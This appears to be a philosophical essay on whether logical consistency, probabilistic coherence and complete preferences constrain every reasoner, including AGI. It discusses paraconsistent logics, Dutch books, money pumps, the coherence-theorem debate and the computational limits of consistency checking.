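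That rule is the more convincing example, because it doesn't depend on what "true" means. But Putnam's claim is about what is rational, so it is a norm. A programmer could easily build a machine that followed the rule. To show that the norm is also a condition of agency, we would need a reason to think that the machine wasn't reasoning.

### Logics that contain contradictions

The minimal principle allows some statements to be both true and false. Classical logic doesn't, because it lets a single contradiction imply every statement. In *The logic of paradox*, Priest (1979) proposed a logic that avoids this result. According to Beall (2013), in *Free of Detachment*, the best candidates for statements that are both true and false are paradoxes such as the liar, "This sentence is false." If the sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, so Priest concludes that it is both.

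His logic has three values: true only, false only, and both. The values of longer statements follow from simple rules.

- "Not" turns true into false and false into true, and leaves "both" unchanged.
- An "or" statement takes the higher value of its two parts, and an "and" statement the lower, where true is highest and false is lowest.
- An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true (true only, or both) whenever all its premises are.

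Let A be the liar sentence, with the value "both", and let B be "Napoleon died in Peru", with the value "false only".

| Statement | Value | At least true? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both | Yes |
| not-A | Both | Yes |
| A and not-A | Both | Yes |
| A or B | Both | Yes |
| B | False only | No |

The contradiction "A and not-A" is at least true while B is not, so a contradiction no longer implies every statement. In the derivation of explosion, the step from A to "A or B" is still valid, but the next step, from "A or B" and "not-A" to B, fails.

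People use that step constantly. A traveller who knows that her passport is in her bag or her coat, and finds it isn't in the bag, looks in the coat. Her inference is invalid in Priest's logic. The inference from A and "if A then B" to B is also invalid there when "if A then B" just means "not-A or B". Beall describes a long-standing objection to the approach, that scientists and mathematicians cannot do their theoretical work without this inference.

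The traveller can still infer the weaker claim that either the passport is in the coat or "the passport is in the bag" is both true and false. Claims about where a passport is are not like the liar sentence, so she can dismiss the second possibility and look in the coat. Priest, in *In Contradiction*, calls such inferences quasi-valid and allows people to rely on them unless they have grounds to suspect a contradiction. This reply is reasonable, but it makes ordinary reasoning depend on judgements about where contradictions are likely, which his logic doesn't supply.

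Priest's logic also complicates the search for Frege's beings. In it, "not both A and not-A" is at least true for every A, including the liar sentence, for which it has the value "both". Someone can therefore affirm the law of contradiction and still accept contradictions, so asking strangers whether they accept the law would be a poor test of their logic. Quine would answer that Priest has changed the meaning of "not". But Priest uses the word as everyone else does when he talks about passports, and he claims that his rules describe its ordinary meaning. The translation argument doesn't settle which of them is right, because giving Priest's "not" a different meaning wouldn't help a translator understand him better.

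#### A computer with conflicting reports

A reasoner can have practical reasons to tolerate contradictions even if none are true. In 1977 Nuel Belnap introduced a four-valued logic for computers that answer questions using several sources of information. Its values record what the sources have reported about a statement:

- *true*, if at least one source has affirmed the statement and none has denied it
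- *false*, if at least one has denied it and none has affirmed it
- *both*, if some have affirmed it and some have denied it
- *neither*, if no source has reported on it

Suppose one hospital record lists a patient as allergic to penicillin and another lists the patient as not allergic. A computer applying classical logic to these records could derive that the patient's blood group is AB, and also that it isn't. Belnap's computer marks the allergy "both", and the conflict doesn't affect its answer about the blood group. As in Priest's logic, the inference from "A or B" and "not-A" to B fails. Belnap also gives up the law of excluded middle, which Priest keeps. If no source has reported on the allergy, "the patient is allergic or is not allergic" has the value "neither", so it is not at least true.

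In *How a Computer Should Think*, Belnap claims only that his logic "should sometimes be used". It may not be enough even for computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes several computers that use this logic and send their results to a server. If one reports that a sentence is true and another reports that it is both true and false, the server needs a further value to record the combination. The logic's four values have sixteen possible combinations, counting the empty one.

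The best logic for a system depends partly on what the system does and how reliable its information is. An AGI might store reports using Belnap's rules, prove theorems with classical logic, and remain undecided about the liar paradox. Being a reasoner doesn't seem to require using one set of rules for everything.

### Why premises are not enough

Whatever logic an agent uses, the agent cannot have it merely as a list of stored statements. Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, gave the classic illustration. The Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle but not the conclusion:

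- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept another premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z. Achilles then adds D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and the Tortoise accepts D but still not Z. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps in Achilles' notebook and expects several million more.

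Each premise Achilles adds is another statement for the Tortoise to apply, and the Tortoise applies none of them. It lacks a disposition to go from A and B to Z. Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer is "learning to do something". Similarly, a computer that stores the rules of logic in a text file derives nothing from them until a program carries them out.

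The point doesn't depend on brains or on any particular logic, so it looks like a universal constraint, as does Cherniak's requirement that an agent make some useful inferences. The Tortoise could still reason very well about everything except triangles.

### Arguments that would move every mind

If accepting an argument requires a certain disposition, the argument has no effect on a mind that lacks it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a 2008 online essay, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on similar considerations to conclude that no argument would persuade every possible mind. He reasoned that a mind is a physical system, and that if one system accepts an argument's conclusion, there could be another that rejects it in response to the same words. A trillion bits could specify two to the trillionth power different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be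 false. In a companion essay, he used Carroll's dialogue to explain that a mind needs some working process before any argument can affect it, and that no argument can give a rock such a process.

Yudkowsky was mainly interested in morality, and some readers assumed that mathematics was different. In 2013, after a commenter insisted that mathematics and science contain universally compelling arguments, Chris Hallquist replied on the forum LessWrong that Yudkowsky's reasoning covers every subject. He argued that someone could design a mind that rejected any given proof, and that this doesn't make mathematics less objective.

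Hallquist is right that objectivity doesn't require universal agreement. A proof that there are infinitely many primes is still valid even if some possible machine would reject it. Frege drew a similar distinction between what is true and what anybody takes to be true.

Whether the rest of the thesis is interesting depends on what counts as a mind. If any physical system that responds to words is a mind, then a tape recorder that plays "no" after every sentence shows that the thesis is true, but only trivially. If only perfect logicians count, then every valid proof from premises they accept persuades them all by definition. The more useful case is a system that acts successfully enough in the world to count as a reasoner. Such a system could reject the proof about primes without ever suffering for it, but it could hardly reject every inference from "if A then B" and A to B, because it would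 then be as helpless as Cherniak's woman below the dam.

Putnam discusses a related argument that he credits to Saul Kripke and ultimately to Aristotle. If someone rejected both that inference and the rule for chaining "if" statements together, we could not argue with that person, because all our arguments use them. Putnam points out that this helps explain why no argument could overthrow basic logic, but not why the logic is true.

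### What every reasoner must rule out

Classical, intuitionist, three-valued and four-valued logics differ on which inferences are valid, and anyone can invent a formal system that leaves out a given rule. A requirement common to all of them therefore can't be a particular law. The best candidate is that there must be some statements a reasoner does not accept.

In Priest's logic, the word "not" is too weak to rule anything out. If every simple statement has the value "both", then so does every statement built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Nothing a person can assert in those terms excludes the possibility that every statement is both true and false. Priest therefore distinguishes rejecting a statement from accepting its negation. He accepts both the liar sentence and its negation, but he rejects the claim that Napoleon died in Peru. In Belnap's computer, marking the allergy "both"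 also rules out marking it "neither". Putnam notes that intuitionists could replace his minimal principle with the principle that no statement is both proved and disproved.

Aristotle gave a reason to think that an agent must rule something out. He asked why a man who claims to accept every contradiction walks to Megara when he thinks he should, and doesn't walk into a well. The man evidently thinks that falling in is worse than not falling in, and doesn't also think the opposite. If he really accepted every statement, he would believe that the well was both in front of him and behind him, and that falling in would both kill him and do him good. These beliefs would give him no more reason to turn left than right. Likewise, it is easy to write a program that answers "true" to every question, but its answers couldn't guide an action or help anyone predict one.

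The requirement that every agent rule something out is weaker than Cherniak's minimal consistency, because an agent could rule out a great deal and never resolve an inconsistency in its beliefs. It also doesn't specify what each agent must rule out, and there may be no single statement that all agents have to reject. An agent might even accept "every statement is true" without harm if it never applied the statement to anything, although Putnam would deny that such an agent meant what we mean by the sentence.

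## Consistent probabilities and preferences

A traveller who packs an umbrella usually thinks rain is likely but not certain. Philosophers call a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, a *credence*. Credences can fit together badly even when no belief contradicts another. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, David Christensen points out that it seems irrational to be more confident of a statement than of an "or" statement that includes it. For example, nobody should think dinner is more likely to be sausages than to be either sausages or pasta.

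An agent that acts in the world has to choose under uncertainty, so people who study artificial agents often expect its credences and choices to be consistent too. *Coherence* means that an agent's credences obey the axioms of probability, or that its preferences obey the axioms of utility theory. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which measured the preferences of language models, calls preferences "coherent" if they "lack internal contradiction".

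Circular preferences are contradictory only in a loose sense. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Having these preferences doesn't mean she believes anything false, because preferences aren't true or false. The main argument against such preferences is that they lead an agent to lose things it values.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

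The probability axioms require an agent's credences in rain and in no rain to add up to 1. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in each, and will therefore pay 60 for a bet on either that returns 100 if won. A bookmaker sells it both bets.

| | It rains | It doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought for 60 | +40 | −60 |
| Bet on no rain, bought for 60 | −60 | +40 |
| Total | −20 | −20 |

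Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. An agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 will instead sell each bet for 40, collect 80, and have to pay out 100. In general, someone can make a Dutch book against an agent if and only if its credences violate the probability axioms. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers still debate what Ramsey meant to show.

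A bookmaker can also profit from the way an agent changes its mind. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example that works for the weather if we multiply his stakes by 100. An agent has a credence of 0.2 that the barometer will fall, and a credence of 0.5 that it will rain if the barometer falls. When the barometer does fall, though, the agent's credence in rain goes up to 0.6. The bookmaker, who knows this in advance, arranges three bets:

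1. The agent pays 2 for a bet that returns 10 if the barometer falls.
2. The agent sells, for 50, a bet that pays 100 if it rains. This bet is off if the barometer doesn't fall.
3. If the barometer falls, the agent buys a matching bet on rain for 60.

If the barometer doesn't fall, the agent loses 2 on the first bet. If it falls, the agent gains 8 on the first bet and loses 10 by selling at 50 and buying at 60, so it loses 2 again. It would have avoided this sure loss by moving to 0.5, its earlier credence in rain given a falling barometer. The rule of updating to the earlier conditional credence is called *conditionalization*. The argument for it needs further assumptions about what evidence the agent might receive, as J. Dmitri Gallow noted in a 2019 abstract on PhilArchive.

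An obvious objection is that the agent could refuse to bet. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky concedes that it is unwise to buy and sell bets at the same price, since anyone eager to trade may know something you don't. He treats the bookmaker as shorthand for cases that involve no gambling. For example, someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails would give up an apple for 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 of an apple on tails, because

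0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04.

The agent in the rain example could also buy one bet and then refuse the other. It would avoid the sure loss, but only by not acting on its credences, which still imply that the pair of bets is worth 120 when it always pays 100.

The probability axioms also require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, which no finite agent can manage. An agent with a credence of 0.5 that the trillionth digit of pi is even would lose bets to a bookmaker who had calculated the digit. But losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson writes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, accordingly requires less than full coherence.

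### Paying to go in a circle

A *money pump* does to preferences what a Dutch book does to credences. Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The academic prefers contract A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige seems worth a slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A, because C pays much more. Starting with A, he pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has his original contract back and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

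An academic who knew all the offers in advance could do better. He would see that if he held B, he would pay to swap it for A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave him with A and less money, which he likes less than keeping C. So he would buy C, which he wants, and stop there.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 in return for making no further offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B. If he refuses that too, the dean will offer to swap A for C, and then stop. The academic reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. So at the second offer he would be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the first offer, he is therefore choosing between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays. He pays because he looks ahead, even though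 he could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

This version assumes that at each point the agent considers only the options still open to it and chooses the one it prefers. Gustafsson calls this assumption *decision-tree separability*, and much of the later dispute is about whether agents must satisfy it.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions on preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. There are four axioms in the usual version:

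- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

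The theorem says that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* *u*, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery with outcomes *o*₁ to *o*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is

*p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*o*ₙ).

Suppose Ann prefers a beach holiday to a city holiday, and prefers both to staying at home. We can give the beach a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between the city and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the beach and a 30 per cent chance of home, the city has a utility of 0.7. She must then prefer an even chance of the beach or the city, with an expected utility of 0.85, to an 80 per cent chance of the beach and a 20 per cent chance of home, with an expected utility of 0.8. Under the theorem,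 Ann chooses as if she had calculated these utilities, whether or not she has.

People often break the independence axiom. In Yudkowsky's adaptation of an example from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Each option in the second pair is a coin toss for the matching option in the first, so by independence people should make the same choice both times. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires *u*($1 million) to be greater than 0.9 × *u*($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

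### The claim that capable agents must be coherent

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would be driven to represent their goals as utility functions. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) applies the claim to every agent, arguing that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or risk losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Yudkowsky similarly thought that a large family of "coherence theorems" all pointed to probabilities and utilities as the way to describe any agent that wasn't visibly defeating itself. If that were true, coherence would be close to a universal constraint, at least for agents good at getting what they want.

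In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley examined the theorems usually cited for this claim and found that none of them supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that an agent that breaks its axioms can't be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that the agent will suffer losses. Dutch book results do involve losses, but they constrain only credences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closer, since it shows that any policy not beaten by another maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

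A commenter replied with a proof that if an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that an agent without circular preferences might still not be an expected utility maximiser. The commenter himself pointed out that giving the agent a price for every switch assumes completeness. They agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or only left out an assumption, and in either case completeness needs a separate argument.

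### Agents with gaps in their preferences

An agent offered two things has to do something, but it can choose without preferring either. It can lack a preference in two ways, and completeness allows only the first. If someone is *indifferent* between two pots containing $10 each, adding a dollar to one pot makes her prefer it. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar. She then has a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. The paper describes an agent with incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions. One function might put the egg thousands of dollars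 above the album and another thousands below. The agent has a definite preference only when every function in the family ranks the same option higher.

A money pump can exploit gaps in preferences. A woman who owns the egg might swap it for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. She might then pay a dollar to swap back, since she doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. She would end up with the egg and a dollar less, though her preferences didn't require her to accept either swap. Thornley suggests that she could protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After turning down the egg, she would keep the album, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg.

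The policy could in principle force her to act against a preference. If somebody took the album away and left her to choose between the egg minus $1 and the egg minus $2, both would be worse than the egg she had given up. Thornley shows that this can't happen if her definite preferences are transitive and she knows which choices are coming, because she would never start a series of choices in which every outcome was worse than something she had refused. If she doesn't know, it might happen, but her ignorance would be at least as much to blame as her preferences.

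Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump that he thinks works against gaps. We can apply it to the egg, assuming that a dollar or two never settles the matter for her. The woman knows that she will get up to four offers, and that accepting one ends the series:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses all the offers, she keeps the egg and pays nothing. At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the album minus $1, with no prospect of anything she prefers to the album, so taking the album is safer. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks getting the egg minus $2, with no prospect of anything she prefers to the egg minus $1,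 so she accepts it and pays the dollar.

Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. It stops her from taking the album minus $1 at the fourth offer if she has refused the album at the third, and from paying $2 if she has refused to pay $1. Refusing the first offer is no longer risky, and she can end up with the egg or the album without paying anything.

Gustafsson would object that the policy violates decision-tree separability. He regards an option she turned down earlier as a sunk cost, since it is no longer available, and thinks it shouldn't affect what she does now. This objection is weak in her case. Under the policy, she never takes something she likes less, and she only settles choices that her preferences leave open. It would be strange to call her irrational for settling them in the way that saves her money. Gustafsson is also asking what rationality requires, whereas Omohundro is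 predicting what capable machines will be like. Even if rationality required separability, an engineer could build a machine that remembered what it had turned down.

Following the policy makes her look more like someone with complete preferences. After giving up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar, just as she would if she preferred the album. Over a long series of connected choices, an observer might have trouble telling her apart from such a person. But if she later faces a separate choice between an egg and an album, she could still pick either one.

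An artificial agent might acquire complete preferences as a contingent result of its training, for reasons unconnected with money pumps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually collect human preference data by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them answer that the two are incomparable. A system trained on those answers could learn a definite ranking that the people never had.

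### Keeping to a plan

An agent that breaks independence can also avoid exploitation by committing itself, but it must give up more to do so. Yudkowsky turns Allais's example into a money pump. A coin toss decides whether a player wins nothing or gets to play a gamble. A switch sets the gamble to either a certain $1 million or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and it starts at the certain million. Before the toss, a player with the usual preferences pays a penny to move the switch, because she prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If the toss lets her play, she pays another penny to move it back, because she now prefers the certain million.

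*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that she should pay the first penny and then leave the switch alone. The essay relies on the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that independence follows if an agent both carries out its plans and chooses at each point by looking only at what is still possible. An agent that gives up the second condition can keep to its plans, violate independence, and still avoid the money pump. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*.

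In a comment on the essay, Thornley summarised Gustafsson's reply that when the time comes to carry out the plan, a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or has changed them. If it has changed them, it can't be used to defend the preferences it started with. The essay's author answered that an agent could have preferences about whole plans, which would stay the same throughout. Such an agent seems possible, but the desire for a certain million, which made people break independence in the first place, would no longer guide what it did after the coin had landed.

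Resolute choice would work even for the academic with circular preferences. He could plan to refuse everything the dean offered and then do so, but at the last offer he would be keeping contract A while preferring C. The woman with the egg and the album never has to act against her preferences like that, so gaps in preferences are much easier to live with than circular preferences.

Agents who dislike unknown odds may also be vulnerable to money pumps. For example, if an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on red than on black. In *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026), Adam Elga and Gustafsson argue that such agents can be exploited under very general conditions, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. An agent that kept to a plan could presumably refuse these trades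 too, though it might again have to act against what it preferred at the time.

### Which agents escape the loss

An agent with circular preferences can lose without meeting anyone like the dean. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis. Yudkowsky also describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, the hospital could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000, even though nobody exploited the administrator. These examples are a good answer to the complaint that exploiters are rare, but they apply only to agents that face choices of this kind. An agent whose preferences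 are circular only among things it never has to choose between loses nothing.

The taxi passenger has wasted time only if she wanted to get somewhere. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace makes a similar point about people who fly to Paris and back. They have paid to end up where they started, but they aren't worried, because they wanted the trip. An observer can make any behaviour fit some utility function by assuming that the agent has preferences about whole histories. Grace treats this as an objection to drawing conclusions about behaviour from coherence, though her title indicates that she thinks the arguments still have some force.

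Gustafsson blocks this way out by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That is reasonable for people, since we have some idea of what it makes sense for a person to want, but it is harder to apply to a machine that might have been built to want almost anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also points out that if something has no preferences of the relevant kind, its choices can't frustrate them. A program that classifies photographs, for example, doesn't lose anything it cares about.

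Some agents are right to accept the losses that inconsistency would bring. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical theory, because calculating the best course of action exactly takes far too much computation. An agent that spent a dollar's worth of computation to avoid losing a penny would be worse off. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but adds that a powerful machine could still look coherent to people, because they might not be able to spot its mistakes. That may be so, but another machine might find those mistakes and profit from them.

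Incoherence is most harmful to an agent that has circular preferences about things it can gain and lose, chooses at each moment by those preferences alone, and often has opportunities to act on them. Coherence is a norm for such an agent in the sense that violating it leads to losses, and *Math for AI safety* suggests that competition may gradually select for agents that avoid those losses. An AGI trading in a market with other fast agents would face strong pressure to drop its circular preferences. It would face much less pressure to decide between the egg and the album, as long as it could remember which one it had turned down.

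## Mathematical limits on every finite reasoner

An agent has to find the conflicts in its beliefs before it can repair them. Someone who believes that a shop is both open and shut will notice quickly, but a person can miss a conflict that involves fifty beliefs even when she has written them all down. Logicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about how hard such conflicts are to find, and these apply to every reasoner, whatever it is made of. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, gives the example of squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. We know in advance that an AGI can't do this, however it rewrites its own code.

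### Checking every combination

The most direct way to test a set of beliefs for consistency is a *truth table*. Each row gives one combination of true and false for the simple statements that make up the beliefs, and the table covers every combination. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. Suppose a host believes that Ann or Bob is coming to dinner, that Bob will come only if Ann does, and that Ann isn't coming. There are two simple statements, so the table has four rows.

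| Ann comes | Bob comes | "Ann or Bob is coming" | "Bob comes only if Ann does" | "Ann isn't coming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | False |
| Yes | No | True | True | False |
| No | Yes | True | False | True |
| No | No | False | True | True |

No row makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent.

Each extra statement doubles the number of rows, so *n* independent statements need 2ⁿ rows. In 1984 Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and asked how it would cope with 138 statements. With present figures, the calculation is:

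- The table has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.
- Light crosses a proton in about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds.
- Checking every row takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ seconds, or 62 billion years.

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old.

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more statements in the same time. Kornai cites an estimate that the whole universe has a computing capacity of about 10¹²⁰ operations, and a truth table for 399 statements has more rows than that. Most people have opinions on far more than 399 matters. These figures support Cherniak's earlier remark that the finitary predicament would be "just as unavoidable" for a creature with a galaxy's resources.

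Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, distinguishes problems like this from ones that are hard only for us. He calls a problem hard in practice if a bigger, faster computer that you could buy would solve it, and hard in principle if even a computer the size of the universe couldn't. Harman had argued that people shouldn't try to remember their original reasons for everything they believe, because this would clutter their minds. Millgram replies that it would be easy to program a computer to keep track of such reasons. When the computer dropped a belief, it would look up which beliefs had rested on it and drop any that had no other support. Forgetting one's reasons is therefore a contingent limit. Filling in a truth table for 399 statements is hard in principle, so an AGI couldn't do it either.

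### The search for a shortcut

Truth tables are only one method, and often a poor one. The host could have reasoned that Ann isn't coming, so Bob isn't either, so it is false that one of them is. We might hope for a method that always finds an argument like this without checking every row.

Computer scientists call a problem manageable if some method solves it and the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. They call this *polynomial time*, and the class of such problems *P*. With 138 statements, *n*³ is about 2.6 million steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second. A wider class, *NP*, contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find a solution that quickly. An organiser might need weeks to find a conference timetable that suits every speaker, but anyone can quickly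 check a finished timetable against the speakers' demands.

Consistency is also quick to confirm if someone hands you the right row of the truth table, because you only have to check that the row makes all your beliefs true. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether such a row exists *satisfiability*, or SAT. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning that it belongs to NP and that every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast general method for checking consistency would therefore also give us a fast way to solve timetables and every other problem in NP.

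The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* shows how such translations work, using one that goes from SAT to a puzzle about diagrams. Suppose the host now has three beliefs, each of which lists three possibilities and requires at least one of them to be true:

1. Ann is coming, or Bob is, or Cat is.
2. Ann isn't coming, or Bob is, or Cat isn't.
3. Ann is coming, or Bob isn't, or Cat is.

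You can draw each belief as a triangle, with a corner for each possibility, and join any two corners in different triangles that contradict each other, such as "Ann is coming" and "Ann isn't coming". The beliefs are consistent if and only if you can pick one corner from each triangle without picking two that are joined. Here you can pick "Bob is coming" from the first two triangles and "Ann is coming" from the third. Anyone with a fast method for solving all such puzzles could use it to check whether beliefs like these are consistent. A standard reference book lists more than 300 NP-complete problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding a short route through many cities.

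Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them. Most computer scientists think there isn't one, which would mean that P and NP are different classes, but nobody has proved this. Cook and Reckhow explain in *On the Lengths of Proofs in the Propositional Calculus* that P equals NP if and only if logic with only "and", "or" and "not" has a polynomial-time decision method. The claim that consistency checking is intractable therefore depends on an assumption, though a very plausible one.

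Even if the assumption is false, the fast method might take *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is too many to be useful. Some problems are certainly outside P. One is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in a version of chess that can be played on a board of any size. Mathematicians have proved that the number of steps this requires grows exponentially with the size of the board.

Showing that beliefs are inconsistent may be harder than showing that they are consistent, because a single truth-table row in which all the beliefs are true proves consistency, while a proof of inconsistency has to rule out every row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some logical truths with fewer than 100 simple statements probably have only astronomically long proofs in the usual systems. Someone who believed the negation of such a truth would be contradicting herself, but nobody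 could write out the proof that she was.

An agent could stay consistent with little computation by keeping one complete picture of the world, which amounts to a single row of the table, and believing only what is true in that picture. But it would have to take a view on every question, including those on which it had no evidence. And when it saw something that didn't fit the picture, it would have to find a new one that fitted the observation and all the beliefs it wanted to keep, which is the original problem again. So a finite agent can be consistent by luck, by believing very little, or by refusing to learn, but it apparently can't have an efficient method that keeps a rich and changing set of beliefs consistent in every case.

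### Hard cases and ordinary ones

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs that involve hundreds of thousands of simple statements, far more than the 399 that would be too many for a universe-sized truth table. A typical solver guesses that some statement is true, works out what follows, and, if it reaches a contradiction, records the guesses that caused it so that it never tries that combination again. This works well on chips because most parts interact directly with only a few others.

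Millgram makes a similar point about beliefs. Harman had objected to reasoning with probabilities because updating *n* beliefs could take about 2ⁿ additions. Millgram answers that it would take that many only if every belief bore directly on every other. His beliefs about the corner grocery bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there. Once he is sure that the newspaper is genuine, he can ignore the grocery when he thinks about Asia. If the connections between beliefs form a tree, with no loops, the time needed for an update grows only with the length of the longest path through it. Real beliefs presumably have some loops, but they are much closer to a tree than to a network in which every belief depends on every other.

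The size of a problem is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Suppose someone believes that 30 pigeons are sitting in 29 holes and that no two share a hole. Spelling this out takes 870 simple statements, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. A child can see by counting that it is impossible. Many solvers rely on a method called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps it needs for this problem grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver that could count would have no trouble, so a result about one method doesn't show that a problem is hard for every reasoner.

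An AGI might therefore find nearly all the conflicts that mattered to its work, but it would be more vulnerable to somebody who deliberately chose hard cases. That person could easily multiply two secret 200-digit primes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is highly unlikely that anyone could recover the factors of a 400-digit number with current equipment. If an agent is told the product and wrongly guesses that the smaller factor ends in 3, its belief contradicts arithmetic, but it has no practical way to find this out. A large quantum computer could factor such numbers, though computer scientists don't expect quantum computers to solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

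Cherniak holds that which inferences an agent finds easy depends on its psychology. *The Universality of Logic* argues against him that certain logical abilities are common to all rational creatures, so a ranking of inferences that puts those abilities out of reach can't describe a rational creature. Complexity theory doesn't settle this dispute, because it measures how fast the work grows as problems get larger, and inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" is a tiny problem. A creature that found this inference impossible would have some difficulty other than a lack of computing power.

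### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A reasoner with endless time and memory could finish any truth table, but the halting problem would still limit it. Alan Turing published the essential argument in 1936, and it is easiest to follow as an argument about prediction.

Suppose a forecaster writes on a card whether Maya will order tea or coffee, and hands it to her before she orders. Maya has decided to read the card and order the other drink, so the prediction will be wrong however intelligent the forecaster is. Maya doesn't need to be clever either, since a lamp wired to switch on when the card reads "off" and stay off when it reads "on" would also make his prediction wrong.

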